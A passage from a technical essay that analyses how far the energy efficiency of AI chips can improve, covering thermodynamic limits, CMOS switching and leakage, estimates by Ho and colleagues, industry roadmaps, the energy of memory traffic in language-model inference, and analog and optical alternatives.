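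This estimate comes from a rough research note, but its baseline is still about right, since Rubin's rated 8-bit efficiency is just under 10¹³ FLOP/J. At a third of peak efficiency, as in the Llama training run, the headroom would be half an order of magnitude larger. Changing the precision makes little difference. By the same reasoning, a 4-bit operation erases about 5 bits, which allows 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Rubin's 4-bit speed is about twice its 8-bit speed, so the headroom is still about 6.6 orders of magnitude.

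The figure of 10 erasures is the weak point because it treats the whole operation as a single step. Real circuits work gate by gate and discard information at nearly every gate. Tye and colleagues repeat an estimate that multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes about 1,000 gates, and so at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A textbook multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 adders of about five gates each, or roughly 340 gates. If each gate erases about one bit, the limit drops to 10¹⁸ FLOP/J and the headroom to 5 orders of magnitude. A better circuit might clear each adder as a unit, losing 1.19 bits per adder instead of about five.

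The number of bits erased per operation could also be lower than 10. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations but involves only 2 million input numbers. A machine that could undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them would have to erase only about 0.004 bits per operation.

The table shows how many orders of magnitude efficiency could rise above 10¹³ FLOP/J in two cases: when each erasure releases only the Landauer minimum of heat, and when each releases the full energy of a 63 kT barrier.

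| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | At kT ln 2 per erasure | At 63 kT per erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 (Davidson and colleagues) | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 340 (multiplier, gate by gate) | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The bottom right-hand figure is the closest to today's chips, which erase at nearly every gate and don't recover the energy that protects each bit. It still leaves out the wires that connect the gates.

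## How far ordinary silicon chips can improve

Nearly all digital chips, including Nvidia's, use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). Most of the energy these chips use goes into moving electric charge onto and off their transistors and wires. Because of this, the best available estimate puts the minimum energy use of CMOS at about 10,000 times the Landauer bound.

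### Where a CMOS chip loses energy

A transistor is a switch whose control terminal, the gate, turns the current through it on or off. CMOS circuits use two complementary kinds, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. In an inverter, the simplest CMOS circuit, one transistor connects the output to the supply, at voltage V, and the other connects it to ground, at 0 volts, so the output is the opposite of the input. The output wire and the gates it connects to act as a capacitor with capacitance C, which represents 1 when charged to V and 0 when discharged.

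Filling the capacitor takes a charge of CV. The supply delivers this charge at its full voltage, V, so it provides CV² of energy. The capacitor's voltage starts at zero and averages V/2 while it fills, so it stores only ½CV². The rest becomes heat in the transistor. A transistor with less resistance fills the capacitor faster but wastes the same amount of energy. When the output later drops to 0, the stored energy also becomes heat, so each change of the output, up or down, turns ½CV² into heat. Adiabatic switching, which charges the capacitor slowly from a rising supply, can avoid most of this loss, but ordinary chips don't use it.

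Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 0.7 V, a typical supply voltage today, a one-millimetre wire loses 49 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule) each time it switches, or 12 million kT. Shrinking a transistor reduces its capacitance, but a wire's capacitance per unit length hardly changes with its size, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half of all switching power, and suggests that the share has grown since.

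Two smaller losses come from current that does no useful work. One is short-circuit loss, which occurs while an input is changing, when both transistors of a pair briefly conduct and current runs straight from the supply to ground. Ho and colleagues quote 20 fJ for this loss in an inverter that uses 100 fJ for charging and discharging. They leave it out of their estimate because it would change the result by a factor of 1.5 at most.

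The other loss is leakage, the trickle of current through a transistor that is switched off. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as some transistors do, the chip would lose 520 of its rated 700 watts to leakage. FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, leak far less. At the low value Ho and colleagues cite for them, the chip would lose only 0.01 watts. Real processors probably fall in between, because designers can accept more leakage in return for other benefits. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury, in *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, calculated that for transistors with 45-nanometre gates, allowing ten times more leakage would cut the energy per switch by 30%, from 33,000 to 23,000 kT, at the same speed.

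### Lowering the voltage

The energy per switch is proportional to V², so halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy. Going from 0.7 V to 0.2 V would cut it by a factor of 12. For decades, chipmakers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which helped sustain Koomey's law. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, date the slowdown to about 2005.

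Heat prevents engineers from lowering the supply voltage much further. In a transistor that is off, electrons face an energy barrier, but thermal motion carries a few of them over it, producing a leakage current. To cut this current tenfold, the barrier must rise by kT ln 10, which requires a gate voltage change of at least 60 millivolts (mV) at 300 K. The voltage change needed for a tenfold change in current is called the subthreshold swing, S. If the supply voltage is too low, a transistor carries only slightly more current when on than when off, and the circuit can no longer distinguish 1 from 0.

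A logic gate has to amplify its input at least a little, or the signal fades as it passes from gate to gate. James Meindl and Richard Swanson worked out the lowest supply voltage at which an inverter can do so:

V_min = 2 (kT/q) ln(1 + S/60 mV),

where q is the charge of an electron and kT/q is about 26 mV. With an ideal swing of 60 mV the result is 36 mV, at which the "on" current is only four times the "off" current. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, put the limit at 48 mV for a more realistic swing of 90 mV. They simulated a chain of inverters at that voltage and found that it still worked, though the signal had shrunk to less than 30 mV.

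However, a circuit running at 48 mV wastes energy. Switching energy falls with V², but below the voltage at which transistors turn fully on, each further cut slows the circuit exponentially. Every gate leaks throughout the calculation, so leakage energy per calculation rises. In a simulated chain of 50 inverters, Zhai and colleagues found that total energy was lowest at 0.2 V and that leakage energy overtook switching energy at 0.18 V. The best voltage is higher in circuits with many idle gates, because these leak without doing any work. Their formula puts the best voltage at no less than about 0.12 V for transistors with a 90 mV swing.

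Chips rarely run at their most energy-efficient voltage because it would make them extremely slow. Zhai and colleagues modelled a 1.8-volt processor that ran at 10% of full speed at 0.55 V and 0.02% at 0.23 V, so matching one chip at full speed would take 5,000 chips at 0.23 V. Newer transistors would lose less speed, but running fewer chips faster would still be cheaper. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A buyer who paid for many more chips to save most of that $3,000 would lose money, although an operator who can't get a larger power connection might value the energy more highly.

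Ho and colleagues also cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 V, made up of 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 V to drive enough current. Manufacturers are approaching that level. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that the newest process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, does especially well below 0.6 V.

Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury also calculated upwards from the minimum voltage, for 45-nanometre transistors. Their inverter needed 36 mV to work at all, 0.26 V to tolerate noise, 0.72 V to switch in a trillionth of a second, and 1.1 V once they allowed for imperfect and uneven transistors. At 1.1 V, driving an identical inverter took about 800 electrons and 33,000 kT of energy. Adding the other gates and the wires that an average gate drives multiplied the energy by 36, to 1.2 million kT. The voltage had increased by a similar factor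 between 36 mV and 1.1 V.

### A model of the limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS could become by adding the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V².

E is the energy of one 4-bit operation. The second term has no factor of ½ because a wire that charges must later discharge. They gave each quantity a range of values that an ideally efficient chip might reach.

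| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q_S, energy to switch a transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J (7 to 240 kT) | earlier estimates for reliable switching without energy recovery |
| N_T, transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, with and without overheads |
| C_L, wire capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads | a tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
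| L, average length of a charged wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing between transistors |
| N, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one per transistor switched |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | the energy optimum, up to the industry's forecast |

Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a published circuit for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers. The circuit has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, or 368 in all. They rounded this down to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole saves a few transistors. On a typical chip, about a tenth of the transistors switch in any clock cycle, which gives the low figure of 30. For the high figure, they allowed ten times as many transistors, for control logic and other overheads, and assumed that almost all of them switch.

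The H100's transistor count gives some support for a tenfold overhead. The chip has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 50,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

They estimated the length of the wires by working backwards from the H100's power, which 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor would account for. That is five times the 48-nanometre gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's gate to the next) of a recent process. They assumed this ratio would hold as transistors shrink. The high end of the range uses a pitch of 38 nanometres, which the industry expects in 2037. The low end uses 2.5 nanometres, based on a gate only as wide as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

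Wire capacitance has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Better insulation between the wires could cut it by a factor of 4 at most, because silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, gives the wires about four times the capacitance they would have with empty space between them. Thinner wires have more resistance and so carry signals more slowly. The tenfold reduction at the low end is therefore optimistic.

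Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges and calculating the efficiency for each set. They sampled on a logarithmic scale, so a voltage between 0.1 and 0.2 V was as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4 V. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 fJ per operation. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

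To compare this with the H100, which has no 4-bit units, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does for the partial products in a simple multiplier. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹² at its peak, so the estimate leaves room for about a 200-fold efficiency gain. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues put the plausible range at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

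A chip at the FP16 limit, running at its full rated efficiency, could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run with about 36 megawatt-hours instead of 22,000. Ho and colleagues also calculate that a year of the world's energy supply would allow about 10³⁵ FP16 operations at this limit, about ten billion times the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Comparison with the chips of 2026

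The table shows the ratio of the efficiency limit to each chip's efficiency at its peak dense rating. The limits for FP16 and FP8 come from the quadratic rule. Rubin's ratios are given as ranges because its power is uncertain.

| Precision | Estimated limit, FLOP/J | Above H100 (2022) | Above B200 (2024) | Above Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 210 | 130 | 130–170 |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 420 | 260 | 120–150 |
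| FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | no FP4 units | 520 | 240–310 |

In four years, chips have gained at most a factor of 1.6 of the original 200 at FP16, or about 9% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. At FP4 they have gained nothing, because the H100's 16-bit efficiency is equivalent to 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule by the quadratic rule, and Rubin achieves only 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³. Comparing Rubin's FP4 efficiency with the FP16 limit mixes two different operations, which makes the remaining factor appear to be less than 20.

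Nvidia's specifications for a complete data centre give similar results. The data centre fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip with everything included. At peak speed, it achieves 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J at FP16 and 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at FP4, which leaves room for improvement by factors of 180 and 340, respectively.

Progress has been fastest at FP8, where Rubin's roughly threefold gain over the H100 works out to a doubling every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that rate continued, chips would reach the estimated FP8 limit in 15 to 20 years.

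### Where a 200-fold gain would come from

The H100 uses about 12,000 kT per switch, based on its power, clock speed and transistor count and assuming that a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. Ho and colleagues assumed a 1 V supply and matched this energy with 240 nanometres of wire. At 0.7 V, the value they give elsewhere for present chips, matching it takes about 490 nanometres, or ten gate pitches instead of five. The next table starts from the corrected figure of 490 nanometres and compares it with the middle of each range in the model.

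| | H100 | Middle of the model's range | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.24 V | 8 |
| Wire per switch | 490 nm | 49 nm | 10 |
| Capacitance per metre | 200 pF | 63 pF | 3 |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 920 | 300 | 3 |

The savings, before rounding, multiply to a factor of about 800. Including the transistors' own energy halves that. The spread of the ranges roughly halves it again, because the larger of the two energy terms in each draw dominates the total.

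The saving from lowering the voltage is the most doubtful. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage because they calculated that it would be negligible at nearly all their efficiency levels, but they assume that the chip keeps roughly its present speed, which it could not do at 0.24 V. Zhai and colleagues found that leakage uses almost as much energy as switching at the optimum voltage, near 0.2 V, and more below it. Including leakage would nearly double the energy in the low-voltage cases that the highest efficiencies depend on.

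The random draws also combine incompatible values. Ho and colleagues didn't know how the parameters depend on one another, so they added some correlation of random strength and direction. But the energy of a switch is the charge it moves multiplied by a voltage, so a switch with the lowest energy in the table and the highest voltage would move about a third of an electron. A switch at the lowest energy, 7 kT, would also make errors far too often. Raising the minimum to the 63 kT needed for reliable storage would cut the middle estimate roughly in half.

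Thirty switches per multiplication is also too few for a busy multiplier. That figure assumes a tenth of the gates switch each cycle, which is typical for a whole chip, where many circuits are idle. In a multiplier that receives new random numbers every cycle, the output of each AND gate changes three eighths of the time. The model's gate count also leaves out the adder that keeps the higher-precision running sum.

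The model's wires are short because Ho and colleagues took the arithmetic unit as representative of the chip. They derived the 240-nanometre figure from the power of the whole H100, so it includes some of the energy used by longer wires, but they assumed that every wire would shrink along with the transistors. A wire across a chip stays long however small the transistors are. They put the energy needed to send one bit across a present chip at 600 fJ, enough for 2,800 operations at the estimated limit. Even at 0.24 V, sending the bit would take about 70 fJ, enough for 350 operations. To get near the limit, a chip would have to use each number hundreds of times close to where it was stored.

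The quadratic rule doesn't describe real chips well. It predicts that FP4 should be 16 times as efficient as FP16, but the factor is 4 on the B200 and almost 9 on Rubin. Short numbers save less than the rule predicts because control circuits, clocks and running sums don't shrink with the inputs. Those parts would add to the energy of a 4-bit operation too, so the 4-bit limit is more likely to be too high than the FP16 limit is to be too low, which makes the FP16 comparison safer. Applying the B200's factor to the 4-bit limit would raise the FP16 limit to 830 times the H100's efficiency, but that is probably the wrong correction.

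Ho and colleagues give the limit from wires alone as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but these figures are wrong because they follow from multiplying by V instead of V². The correct range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The error doesn't seem to affect the result. The simulation must have used V², because with V the geometric mean could not have exceeded 3.6 × 10¹⁵.

Most of these problems suggest that the real limit for this kind of chip is lower than the estimate, perhaps by a factor of several. But Ho and colleagues' model covers only digital processors that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and don't recover the energy used in switching. It excludes analog circuits, computing inside the memory, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and reversible computing, so such hardware could exceed the limit without contradicting the model.

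### Industry roadmaps

The chip industry forecasts a much smaller improvement than a factor of 200. Chipmakers have traditionally aimed to cut the energy per switch by more than 30% with each new manufacturing generation, every two or three years. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) forecasts an average cut of only 11% per generation over six generations from 2020 to 2034. That would reduce the energy by a factor of 2 in total, compared with 8.5 for six cuts of 30%. The roadmap attributes the slowdown to the difficulty of further reducing voltage and capacitance, and forecasts that feature sizes will level off around 2028.

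The outlook in the 2022 edition is no better. In *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, Frank and Lewis (2022) interpret it as projecting about a twofold gain in the efficiency of the basic devices by 2037. They calculate that a single transistor channel would then hold about 14 electrons and use about 80 kT of energy to switch. Frank and Lewis, who both work at Sandia National Laboratories, present these figures as a reason to turn to reversible computing.

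The roadmap and the model agree better than they first appear to. With the roadmap's values for 2037 (0.6 V, a gate pitch of 38 nanometres and unchanged wire capacitance), the model's wire term per switch falls by a factor of 1.7. Simpler circuits that need fewer switches could perhaps add another factor of 3. The rest of the 200-fold gain depends on voltages around 0.25 V, much shorter wires and better insulation, none of which the industry expects within its planning period.

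Newer plans suggest that short wires will be harder to achieve by shrinking alone. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chipmakers, keeps the gate pitch at 42 nanometres from about 2030 onwards. Transistors would still become denser, mainly because manufacturers would stack them. Stacking can shorten wires even when the pitch stays the same, so the model's assumption that wire length and gate pitch shrink together may be too strict.

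Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* also forecasts an end to progress from miniaturisation, though for speed rather than energy. It fitted a trend to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres. It projects that speed at 32-bit precision will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Rubin, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, is already within that range. The forecast excludes gains from stacking and from the special matrix units that perform most machine-learning computation.

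### The thousandfold target

A far more ambitious US Department of Energy programme, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), aims to double the efficiency of microelectronics every two years, for a 1,000-fold gain in twenty years. Slides from the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) show that the original goal, in January 2022, was for this doubling to come on top of the one that miniaturisation still brought every 2.5 to 3 years. Taken literally, the two together would give a gain of 100,000 to 260,000 times in twenty years, although the slides state the target only as more than 1,000. The U.S. Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge*, which companies and laboratories sign, omits the extra requirement and sets the date at 2040. Doubling every two years from 2022 would give only a 512-fold gain by then.

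A gain of 1,000 from the H100's level is about one standard deviation above the estimate of Ho and colleagues, so under their model ordinary CMOS has roughly a one-in-six chance of reaching it. But EES2 isn't limited to ordinary CMOS, or even to hardware. Kaarsberg and Shankar list 55 technologies, including carbon nanotubes, computing inside memory, optical connections, brain-inspired chips and tunnel transistors. In tunnel transistors, electrons pass through the barrier instead of climbing over it, so the 60 mV swing no longer applies and the voltage can fall further. Kaarsberg and Shankar expect none of these technologies to reach the target alone.

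The programme also measures efficiency in three ways: energy per bit, per instruction and per application. Better software can reduce the energy per application by using fewer operations, even if the energy per operation stays the same. Applications could therefore become a thousand times more efficient even if CMOS improved by only a factor of 10 or 20 per operation. Kaarsberg and Shankar describe the roadmap as a challenge to developers and not a forecast. In September 2026, EES2 held a meeting at Stanford University about how to reach the next factor of 1,000.

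## The energy spent on moving data

The estimated limit for CMOS arithmetic assumes that most numbers are already close to the circuits that multiply them. A large language model has too many parameters to fit there, so they are stored in separate memory chips. Moving a parameter from memory to the processor can take far more energy than multiplying it.

### Energy per bit

Longer wires use more energy. At 0.7 V, a 25-millimetre wire across a large chip uses about 0.6 pJ per bit for random data, which makes the wire switch on half of the bits. This figure matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Carrying an 8-bit number that far takes about 5 pJ, roughly 40 to 50 times what Rubin uses for an 8-bit operation at its peak rating.

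AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips beside the processor. DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. To read a bit, the memory opens a whole row, connecting its capacitors to amplifiers. The bit then travels across its chip, down through the stack and over to the processor. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference processor, gives 0.18 pJ per bit for opening the row and 0.25 pJ for the interface to the processor. The reported total for HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, is 3.44 pJ, so most of the energy goes into the wiring between the row and the interface.

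The only direct measurement is twice as high, at 6.9 pJ per bit. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, had three H200s read data continuously at 4.52 terabytes per second. The memory drew 248 watts on average, about 35% of the chip's rated power. Their model gives 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit for the next generation, HBM4. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give rough figures for HBM4 that imply 3.1 pJ. The lower figures may leave out standby power or be based on data that causes little switching in the memory's wires. In tests on older HBM2 chips, Olgun and colleagues found that making one set of internal wires switch at every transfer raised power by 29%.

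Memory takes a large share of a new chip's power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Rubin chip can read about 22 terabytes per second. At 3.1 to 6.7 pJ per bit, that would take roughly 550 to 1,200 watts of the chip's reported 1,800 to 2,300.

| Path | Energy per bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one package | 0.25 pJ | industry specification, used in *RPU* |
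| Across a large chip | 0.6 pJ | calculated, 25 mm at 0.7 V |
| Between the two processors of a Grace Hopper | 1.3 pJ | Nvidia's rating |
| Other electrical links between chips | 1–10 pJ | Ho and colleagues |
| HBM3E to processor | 3.4 pJ reported, 6.9 pJ measured | *RPU*; Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM4 to processor | 3.1 pJ rough, 6.2–6.7 pJ modelled | Ma and Patterson; Olgun and colleagues |
| Optical link, plug-in module | 19 pJ | Nvidia's power figures |
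| Optical link, built in beside the switch chip | 5.6 pJ | Nvidia's power figures |

### One token for one user

A language model writes one token at a time, and a conventional model needs every parameter for each token. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing such models, follows the usual practice of estimating the energy as

energy per token = bits read × energy per bit + operations × energy per operation.

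A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each has to read 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits to use every parameter once. This takes 2.8 joules at 5 pJ per bit, the value Ho and colleagues quoted, or 3.9 joules at the measured 6.9 pJ. The arithmetic takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which use 0.07 joules at 0.5 pJ each, slightly more per operation than the H100's peak 8-bit rating. Fetching the parameters therefore takes 40 to 55 times as much energy as computing with them.

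Reading the data also takes far longer than the arithmetic. An H200 needs about 15 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes, while the arithmetic would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The estimate excludes the energy the rest of the chip uses while it waits. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) multiplies the memory term by a correction factor for stalls and contention, fitted to measured energy use.

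Shorter numbers save energy here because there is less data to move, not because the arithmetic is simpler. Storing the parameters at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the parameter data read from memory, even if the processor converts them back to a longer format before multiplying. In *Any-Rate*'s comparisons at equal accuracy, tripling the energy of memory access changed the saving from compression by less than 0.4 percentage points, because memory already accounted for nearly all the energy.

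### Sharing the parameters among users

A processor that serves many users can use batching, which means fetching each parameter once and applying it to all their tokens. With N users, each byte of parameters supports 2N operations instead of 2. Training and prompt processing have the same advantage, because the model can process many tokens together.

Batching doesn't reduce the energy spent reading stored context, because each user has a different conversation. The model uses the whole conversation to produce each new token, through an operation called attention. To avoid recalculating everything, it stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token. Llama 3.1 70B keeps 2,048 of these numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, or 0.16 megabytes per token at 8 bits. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it for every new token.

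The table shows the energy per token for this model with 8,192 tokens of context per user, at 6.9 pJ per bit and 0.5 pJ per operation.

| Users served together | Reading parameters | Reading context | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 J | 0.07 J | 0.08 J | 4.0 J |
| 8 | 0.48 J | 0.07 J | 0.08 J | 0.64 J |
| 56 | 0.07 J | 0.07 J | 0.08 J | 0.22 J |
| 512 | 0.01 J | 0.07 J | 0.08 J | 0.16 J |

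Serving 56 users at once instead of one cuts the energy per token by a factor of 18, but a further ninefold increase in users cuts it by only about a quarter. Larger batches also need more memory (512 such conversations would fill about 690 gigabytes) and make every user wait longer for each token.

Long conversations increase memory's share of the energy again. With 131,072 tokens of context, reading the keys and values takes 1.2 joules per token, however many users share the machine. Each stored byte supports only 16 operations in this model, so fetching it takes about seven times as much energy as computing with it.

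Many recent models are also harder to batch because they have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only a few blocks of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such blocks per layer and uses 8 for each token, so a block serves one token in 32 on average. The batch has to be 32 times larger for each block to serve as many tokens as it would if every token used it.

Traffic between processors adds little to the energy in this example. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 70-billion-parameter model serving 56 users on one large chip. Each layer read 1.8 gigabytes from memory but sent only 3.7 megabytes between the two halves of the chip. If the halves were separate chips joined by the least efficient optical link in the table, that traffic would use less than a thousandth of a joule per token. Models spread over many chips send more, and links typically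 draw power even when idle. Ma and Patterson argue that delay is the bigger problem for inference, because the messages are small and frequent.

### Memory on top of the processor

Engineers can shorten the path data travels by stacking memory and processor. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting arithmetic into the bottom chip of an HBM stack would cut power by a factor of 2 to 3. Long and colleagues find that stacking barely changes the energy per token, because they assume 1.0 pJ per bit for links to memory on top of the processor and 1.3 pJ for memory beside it. Neither result is a measurement. The smaller saving seems more plausible for ordinary DRAM, since a bit still has to cross its own memory chip and travel down the stack.

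The design in *RPU* shortens those inner wires by making the memory smaller. A 768-megabyte stack would use 1.45 pJ per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E, but would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. The 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 92 of these stacks.

Stacking also traps heat. In simulations by Long and colleagues, HBM on top of a processor producing 120 watts per square centimetre could deliver only 3.1 terabytes per second before the processor overheated, compared with 14.9 for HBM beside it. Their own design stands the memory chips on edge with coolant flowing between them. It would reach 45 terabytes per second, but only with much finer connections than anyone has demonstrated. With present connections it would reach 2.6, less than ordinary HBM. The design mainly improves speed, producing 2.1 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second.

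### Computing inside the memory

Another approach puts arithmetic circuits into the memory, so that only results have to leave. Ma and Patterson say this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but they consider it a poor fit for data centres. Circuits made with a DRAM process are slow and use a lot of power, and software has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Reading the memory cells still takes energy. In *Sangam* (2025), a design for DRAM modules with built-in processing, it accounts for 1.74 of the 1.92 watts that each chip uses.

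Analog in-memory computing goes further by multiplying numbers inside the memory cells, so the stored numbers never move. Each cell stores a number as an electrical property, such as its conductance. An input signal drives a current through the cell in proportion to the product of the input and the stored number, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire.

Engineers have built such chips on a small scale. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, a review, describes a speech-recognition system with 45 million parameters spread over five chips, the best of which achieved 12.4 trillion operations per joule. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 0.011 joules, even for a single user. But the model would fill about 7,800 of these chips, and the estimate excludes the energy needed to move data between them.

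The largest claimed saving is for attention. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes arrays of "gain cells", which store keys and values as charge on capacitors and can be rewritten quickly. In the 2025 journal version, one attention head (one of the parallel units that perform attention) uses 6.1 nanojoules per token, which is 70,000 times less than an H100 uses, by the team's estimate.

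Most of the 70,000-fold ratio comes from the choice of baseline. The design handles GPT-2, a small model, with 1,024 tokens of context. The ratio implies that the H100 used 0.43 millijoules per head, but reading the head's keys and values from HBM at 16 bits per number would take only about 0.014 millijoules, or 3% of that. The rest is presumably the overhead of running a small task on a large chip. Per operation, the analog circuit uses 0.023 pJ, only two to three times less than Rubin at its peak 4-bit rating, though Rubin would also have to fetch the data.

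Digital control and routing take 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules, the analog arrays take 1.8, and the converters that write the stored values take 0.33. Converters can use much more energy in other designs. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) warns that the number of attention scores grows with the context, so converting each one to digital form can cancel the savings. Leroux and colleagues avoid this conversion by passing the scores from one array to the next as pulses of varying length.

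The figure leaves out every other part of the model, including the layers that hold most of its parameters. It also comes from circuit simulations, not a finished chip. The chip area needed for storage is another obstacle. At the layout's half a square millimetre per head, storing one user's 8,192-token conversation with Llama 3.1 70B would take about 5,000 square millimetres, the area of six of the largest chips that manufacturers can print in one piece. The team expects denser, stacked cells to reduce this considerably.

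A fabricated device has shown a smaller energy saving. The *perovskite neuromorphic engine for transformer architectures* performs every step of attention in analog form, and on small image tasks it used 1.7% of the energy of a graphics workstation.

### Optical links

Light in a glass fibre loses very little energy over the length of a data centre, and an optical link doesn't have to charge a wire along the way. The link uses energy mainly in the lasers and the electronics at each end, so its energy use hardly depends on distance.

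The usual optical module plugs into the front of a network switch. Signals cross several centimetres of circuit board to reach it, which weakens them so much that the module needs a chip that uses a lot of power to restore them. In 2025 Nvidia announced switches with the optical parts mounted beside the switch chip. By the company's figures, this cuts the power of a 1.6-terabit-per-second port from 30 watts to 9, or from 19 to 5.6 pJ per bit at full traffic. These figures cover only the port, not the switch chip that routes the data. A lightly used link would also use more energy per bit.

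At 5.6 pJ per bit, optics would not save energy on the memory reads that dominate the token example. It would use more than 20 times the energy of HBM's present interface, and the energy spent inside the memory would stay the same. But it could let many processors share memory that is too far away to reach over copper.

### Whether physics sets a minimum

Claude Shannon's theory of communication appears to set a minimum energy for sending a bit. For a signal of power P in a channel of bandwidth W with thermal noise, the greatest possible rate in bits per second is

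C = W log₂(1 + P/kTW).

Dividing the signal power P by the channel capacity C gives the energy per bit. This energy is lowest when the signal is weak compared with the noise, where it approaches kT ln 2, which is also Landauer's bound for erasure. Sending more bits per second through the same bandwidth raises the energy per bit, to about 100 kT when the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* connects this result to physicist Léon Brillouin's older principle that acquiring a bit must dissipate at least kT ln 2.

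Landauer rejected that conclusion in 1996. Shannon's formula gives the energy that the signal must carry, but it doesn't require that energy to become heat. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) makes the same point. The formula also applies only to channels in which noise adds to the signal. Landauer pointed out that storing a bit has no minimum energy, and that a memory on a moving cart is a communication channel.

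Landauer also described a chain of particles to show that nothing has to travel the whole distance. Each particle sits in a potential that can slowly change from one well to two and back. A particle locked in its left or right well pushes gently on its neighbour while the neighbour's single well splits, so the neighbour settles on the same side. Once the bit has been copied, the first potential slowly returns to a single well while the copy holds its particle in place. This undoes the copy without erasing anything, and friction can be made as small as desired by slowing each step. Only transmission errors then make some energy dissipation unavoidable, because correcting them discards information. Landauer didn't offer the scheme as practical, since it needs machinery along the entire route.

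Ordinary links don't work this way. A logic gate or a wire on a chip switches its input suddenly and then waits for the output to settle. Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*, proved that any such channel must release more than kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it delivers. For a two-state channel that settles into thermal equilibrium, with equally likely 0s and 1s and a small error rate ε, their formula gives an average of about

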